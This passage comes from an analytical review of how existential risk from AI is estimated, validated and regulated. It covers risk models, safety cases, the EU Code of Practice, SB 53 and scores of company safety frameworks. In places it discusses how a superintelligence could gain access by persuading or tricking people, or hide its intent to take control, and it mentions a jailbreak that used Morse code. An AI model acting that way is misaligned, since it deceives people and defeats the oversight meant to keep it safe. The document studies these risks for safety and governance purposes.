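This objection is right that failing to find a path is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an analyst starts out 50% confident that a dangerous path exists. For a familiar machine, experts might miss such a path only 10% of the time, so a thorough search that finds nothing should lower the analyst's confidence to about 9%. For a superintelligence, experts might miss it 90% of the time, so the same search should lower that confidence only to about 47%.

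Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who claims AI is an existential danger must give a credible account of how it could lead to a permanent outcome. That is fair if the account can be general. Requiring every physical step to be known in advance is too strict for deciding whether a superintelligence is safe to build, because the people least able to predict the system would find the fewest reasons to worry.

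But the chess comparison assumes that both players start with a full set of pieces. A grandmaster with only a king cannot checkmate anyone. An AI needs some way to affect the world, whether through computer networks, machines or people who follow its advice, and at first it has only what people give it. A superintelligence might persuade or trick people into giving it more, so restrictions are not a guarantee, but they make it much less obvious that it would win regardless of its circumstances.

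Pathway analysis can therefore still be useful at the points that many unknown paths would share. Analysts may be unable to predict a superintelligence's plan, but they can find out which systems it could reach, who could give it more access and whether essential services could run without it. They can also examine the period before it exists, when decisions are still made by companies and governments, whose behaviour is much easier to study. Chin's early barrier is to halt development before AI automates too much of its own research. This does not require knowing what a superintelligence would do, but it does require developers to recognise in time that they are approaching that point and be willing to stop.

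## How the results are tested and used

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts can't show a risk model is accurate until they have seen the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would do little to show which analyst's estimate is more accurate. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. The first estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second a 99.9% chance. Ten such years would therefore shift the odds between the two estimates by only about 10%, in favour of the lower one.

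### Tests that need no catastrophe

Researchers can score forecasts about nearer events, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its 2022 tournament. Such scores can identify people who understand how fast AI is improving, but in that tournament the scores had no meaningful correlation with views on long-term risk, so they could not show who was right about extinction.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a similar test for risk models. If a model also predicts smaller, more common disasters, analysts can compare those predictions with events. If a model predicts two serious AI incidents a year and nine occur, it is probably wrong, because it implies that the chance of nine or more is only about one in 4,000.

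A model that passes this test may still be badly wrong about extinction. Suppose two models both predict ten AI incidents a decade that cost over $100 million. In the first, each tenfold increase in cost makes incidents ten times rarer, and in the second it makes them only three times rarer. If ten such incidents occur and two of them cost over $1 billion, both models fit about equally well. But the probability of a disaster costing over $1 trillion is more than 100 times as high in the second model as in the first. Extinction is even further outside the range of the data. It may also differ in kind from ordinary accidents, since an AI that meant to take control might cause no incidents beforehand.

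Analysts can also *backtest* a model by running it on past conditions and comparing the results with what happened. Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts, who warned that even cyberattack records are poorly suited to backtesting. Estimates of the damage vary widely between sources, and catalogues of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers use AI for more of their work, analysts will find it harder to estimate what would have happened without it.

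Experiments can replace or correct experts' guesses about some steps of a risk model. In an *uplift study*, researchers give an AI model to some novices but not others, and compare how well the two groups complete a task such as hacking a practice system. But if researchers have tested nine of the ten steps to a catastrophe, and the last could have a probability anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the estimate for the whole sequence is still uncertain by a factor of 100. For extinction, the untested steps are likely to be the last ones.

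In a *sensitivity analysis*, analysts vary each input across its plausible range and see how much the result changes. If doubling an input barely changes the result, they needn't put much effort into measuring it better. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. A model that left out the most dangerous route to catastrophe could pass both tests, because neither compares the model with the real world.

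Separate teams can model the same danger and compare their results. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. No model has a record of predicting extinction that could be used to set such weights, but comparing models can still help with decisions. If one model's estimate of the damage from AI misuse is $1 billion a year and another's is $50 billion, closer monitoring may still rank above stricter identity checks in both. A government would then have some reason to pay for monitoring first. If the rankings differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible.

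Agreement between models is reassuring only if they have no common cause of error. Two arguments that an AI system is safe could both fail if they relied on the same misleading test.

Finally, analysts can keep a register of the assumptions behind each estimate and the evidence for them. When a developer releases a much more capable system or investigators report a new kind of attack, analysts can check which assumptions no longer hold. Most workshop participants preferred updating risk models after such events to updating them only on fixed dates. A register can help analysts spot outdated estimates, but it can't include assumptions they never noticed making.

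### Correcting for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues offer a way to allow for such unnoticed mistakes. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% if it is. Then:

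P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

The risk is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the stated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the stated risk to one in a billion would hardly change the total. The table shows how much the total depends on the other two numbers.

| Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk, when the stated risk is one in a million |
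|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | One in a million | One in a million |

Retraction rates give analysts some evidence about how often arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher.

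"Probing the Improbable" divides errors into three kinds. The *theory* may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it. The *model* may leave something out even though the theory is sound, as when the designers of a 1954 nuclear test neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. The *calculation* may also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

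The risk if the argument is wrong is much harder to estimate. One safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the chance of the collider producing matter that could destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The argument treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but did not account for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion was roughly right despite the flaw.

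Very small estimates deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be vastly greater than that. Independent arguments can reduce this problem, and the main analysis of black holes at the collider had three. The first was that any black holes should evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have shown whether they were dangerous. The third was that even if both of those claims were wrong, the long survival of dense stars would still be evidence of a limit on how fast a black hole could grow.

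Ord and colleagues argue that the correction doesn't forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Powerful AI is different because people have described mechanisms, though they disagree about how plausible these are.

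The correction makes little difference to moderate estimates. With the same 1% chance that the argument is wrong and 5% risk in that case, a stated risk of 10% falls only to 9.95%. When the stated risk is close to 100%, the correction can lower it by several percentage points. Someone who argues that catastrophe is 99% likely, but admits a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and a 50% risk in that case, should estimate the risk at about 94%.

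In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a one in a million chance of causing extinction by 2030. Applying the formula to that figure could count the same doubt twice, because a personal forecast should already include the possibility that the forecaster's reasoning is wrong. The formula is better suited to cases where a developer calculates a tiny risk from one argument, such as the claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

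### The research agenda from the 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues published their workshop findings in September 2026. They focus on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and list research priorities in five areas without ranking the areas.

| Area | Problems they want researchers to tackle first |
|---|---|
| Structure of the model | Common standards for reporting AI tests, and tests designed for specific scenarios |
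| Scope and detail | How to judge what share of the total risk a model covers, how much detail the data can support, and how to combine models that disagree |
| Evidence | Whether superforecasters or language models can replace scarce human experts |
| Validation | Measures of quality borrowed from other fields, and experiments that test parts of a model |
| Institutions | Who builds and who checks the models, what they must disclose, and how to protect people who report risks |

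The problem of coverage matters most for extinction. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods in effect give a *lower bound* on the risk, because analysts model only some of the ways harm could occur. If the modelled scenarios alone exceed the acceptable risk, the system is too dangerous, since adding other scenarios can only raise the total. But a lower bound can't show that a system is safe enough, which a developer has to establish before releasing it.

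Jackson and colleagues prioritise, in the near term, institutions that let people repeatedly build, check and revise risk models. They recommend that organisations not audit developers to which they provide services. Participants were drawn to a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. But they noted that governments can press for cautious wording because the panel works by consensus. AI developers and the countries that host them would have strong reasons to do the same.

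### Capability thresholds and safety cases

AI companies set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and rarely base decisions on a probability of catastrophe. OpenAI, for instance, has defined one threshold as AI that speeds up research so much that, for several months in a row, a major model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Jackson and colleagues call such abilities sources of risk and distinguish them from risk itself. Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at designing viruses. One gives access to 50 vetted laboratories, and the other lets anyone download its model. Both models have crossed the same threshold, but the second creates a much larger risk. The risk from an unchanged model can also rise, for example if the necessary laboratory equipment becomes cheaper.

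Thresholds are still useful, because developers can test for an ability before anyone comes to harm. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of over 100 AI specialists, calls them useful markers for further action. But it warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. For example, researchers found after one system's release that it would reliably explain how to build a bomb if the user asked in Morse code.

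A developer can connect the ability to the risk by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. Google DeepMind used one for one of its models. The developer usually argues that the model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Each argument needs different evidence. For example, failed attempts to make the model hack a network support the first argument, but they aren't evidence that the safeguards work.

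A safety case makes the reasoning explicit, so reviewers can challenge particular steps. It doesn't normally cover every possible danger or give a probability, so Jackson and colleagues want developers to use risk models as evidence within it. The correction for flawed arguments also applies to safety cases, because if a case implies a negligible risk, the chance that it is mistaken may be the largest part of the remaining risk.

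### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Developers may instead use other suitable methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later.

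Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commit to a four-step process before releasing a model:

1. They identify the large-scale risks it could pose.
2. They analyse each risk.
3. They decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, they add safeguards and start again.

They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. Few public P(doom) figures would meet that standard.

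However, developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to meet a numerical limit set by others. Jackson and colleagues add that the Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts have not agreed on a definition. A regulator would therefore find it hard to prove that a developer had chosen an inadequate method.

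California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. Jackson and colleagues describe these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Extinction would qualify, but so would an event that killed 51 people. A company could therefore study many catastrophic risks without examining how any of them might become existential.

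*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives the company a reason to keep its promises, but also to make them vague.

### What developers have published

Stelling and colleagues, from SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table gives the results most relevant to existential risk.

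| What the framework should contain | Scores |
|---|---|
| An account of how each risk could lead to harm (risk modelling) | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, the others 4–29% |
| A way to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed | 0–10% |
| A limit on risk that combines probability and severity | 0–10% |
| Measures to show that a model will stay under control | Median 6%, highest 30% (OpenAI) |

xAI set out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and Meta described threat scenarios for each outcome it wanted to prevent. But no company gave probabilities or severity scores for its risk models. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not state what chance of this it would accept.

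OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk. That could be true for each company separately, but the world could still become much less safe if they all lowered their standards in turn.

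The scores measure what companies have promised in one document, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect. Stelling and colleagues also based their criteria on an earlier proposal that some of them had helped to write, and SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, the company that came third. Another group's ratings put Google DeepMind well above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight. The lack of published probabilities is a firmer finding, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

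### Whose assumptions shape the analysis

Even a well-tested estimate depends on what its authors count as a catastrophe and which responses they consider possible. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small, unrepresentative group has made these choices for the whole field of existential risk. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of its funding.

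Cremer and Kemp object on moral grounds to what they call the *techno-utopian approach*, which combines the hope that technology will create beings with better lives than ours, the view that more happy lives are better, and the belief that effects on the distant future matter most. Under an influential early definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put this future in the same category as extinction.

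Defining existential catastrophe as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent disempowerment avoids that result but still requires value judgements. Cremer and Kemp ask why a future without industry would be so terrible for someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality. They concede that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, and recommend studying its likelihood separately from which futures are good. Analysts can do this by reporting a separate probability for each outcome, as Christiano partly did when he gave different figures for an AI takeover and for humanity irreversibly messing up its future.

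The empirical objection is that many researchers assume somebody will build dangerous technology whatever others do. People who believe this tend to recommend research on making AI safe and to neglect bans or delays. Cremer and Kemp point to the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. One treaty is weak evidence that countries could agree to restrain AI, which promises far greater profits and military advantages, but it is reason enough for analysts to defend the assumption instead of building it into their models. The assumption is also less common than it was. In September 2026, for example, several laboratory heads called for slower development.

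Cremer and Kemp also complain that researchers look for a single hazard that could kill everyone and pay too little attention to what makes societies vulnerable to it. This criticism fits RAND's separate studies of nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering fairly well. It applies less to Kasirzadeh's work on accumulating disruptions, *Gradual Disempowerment* and the STPA studies, which all examine how institutions fail.

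More recent evidence partly supports the criticism. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, data centres and politics. They argue that numerical estimates make speculation look objective. However, they searched in September 2024, before most of the process-level studies appeared, and only in two academic databases. Much of the most influential work, including Carlsmith's report and *AI 2027*, was published elsewhere.

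*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities by pointing out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements, and waiting for better ones is also a choice. This is a good defence, provided that people can see how rough the probabilities are.

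Cremer and Kemp raise another problem with multiplying probabilities by the value at stake. If the future could contain an astronomical number of people, even a one in a trillion chance of saving it would outweigh almost any present need. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that this doesn't matter for AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Cremer and Kemp had already objected that this answer works only if the estimates are trustworthy. But the possible deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough for a government to take a 1% risk seriously, without counting trillions of future lives.

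The reply does not address who should decide which risks are worth taking. Two people who agree that a new AI system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe may disagree about whether to accept that risk in the hope of curing diseases. Cremer and Kemp want a wide range of citizens to debate such choices, not just the specialists who estimated the 1%.
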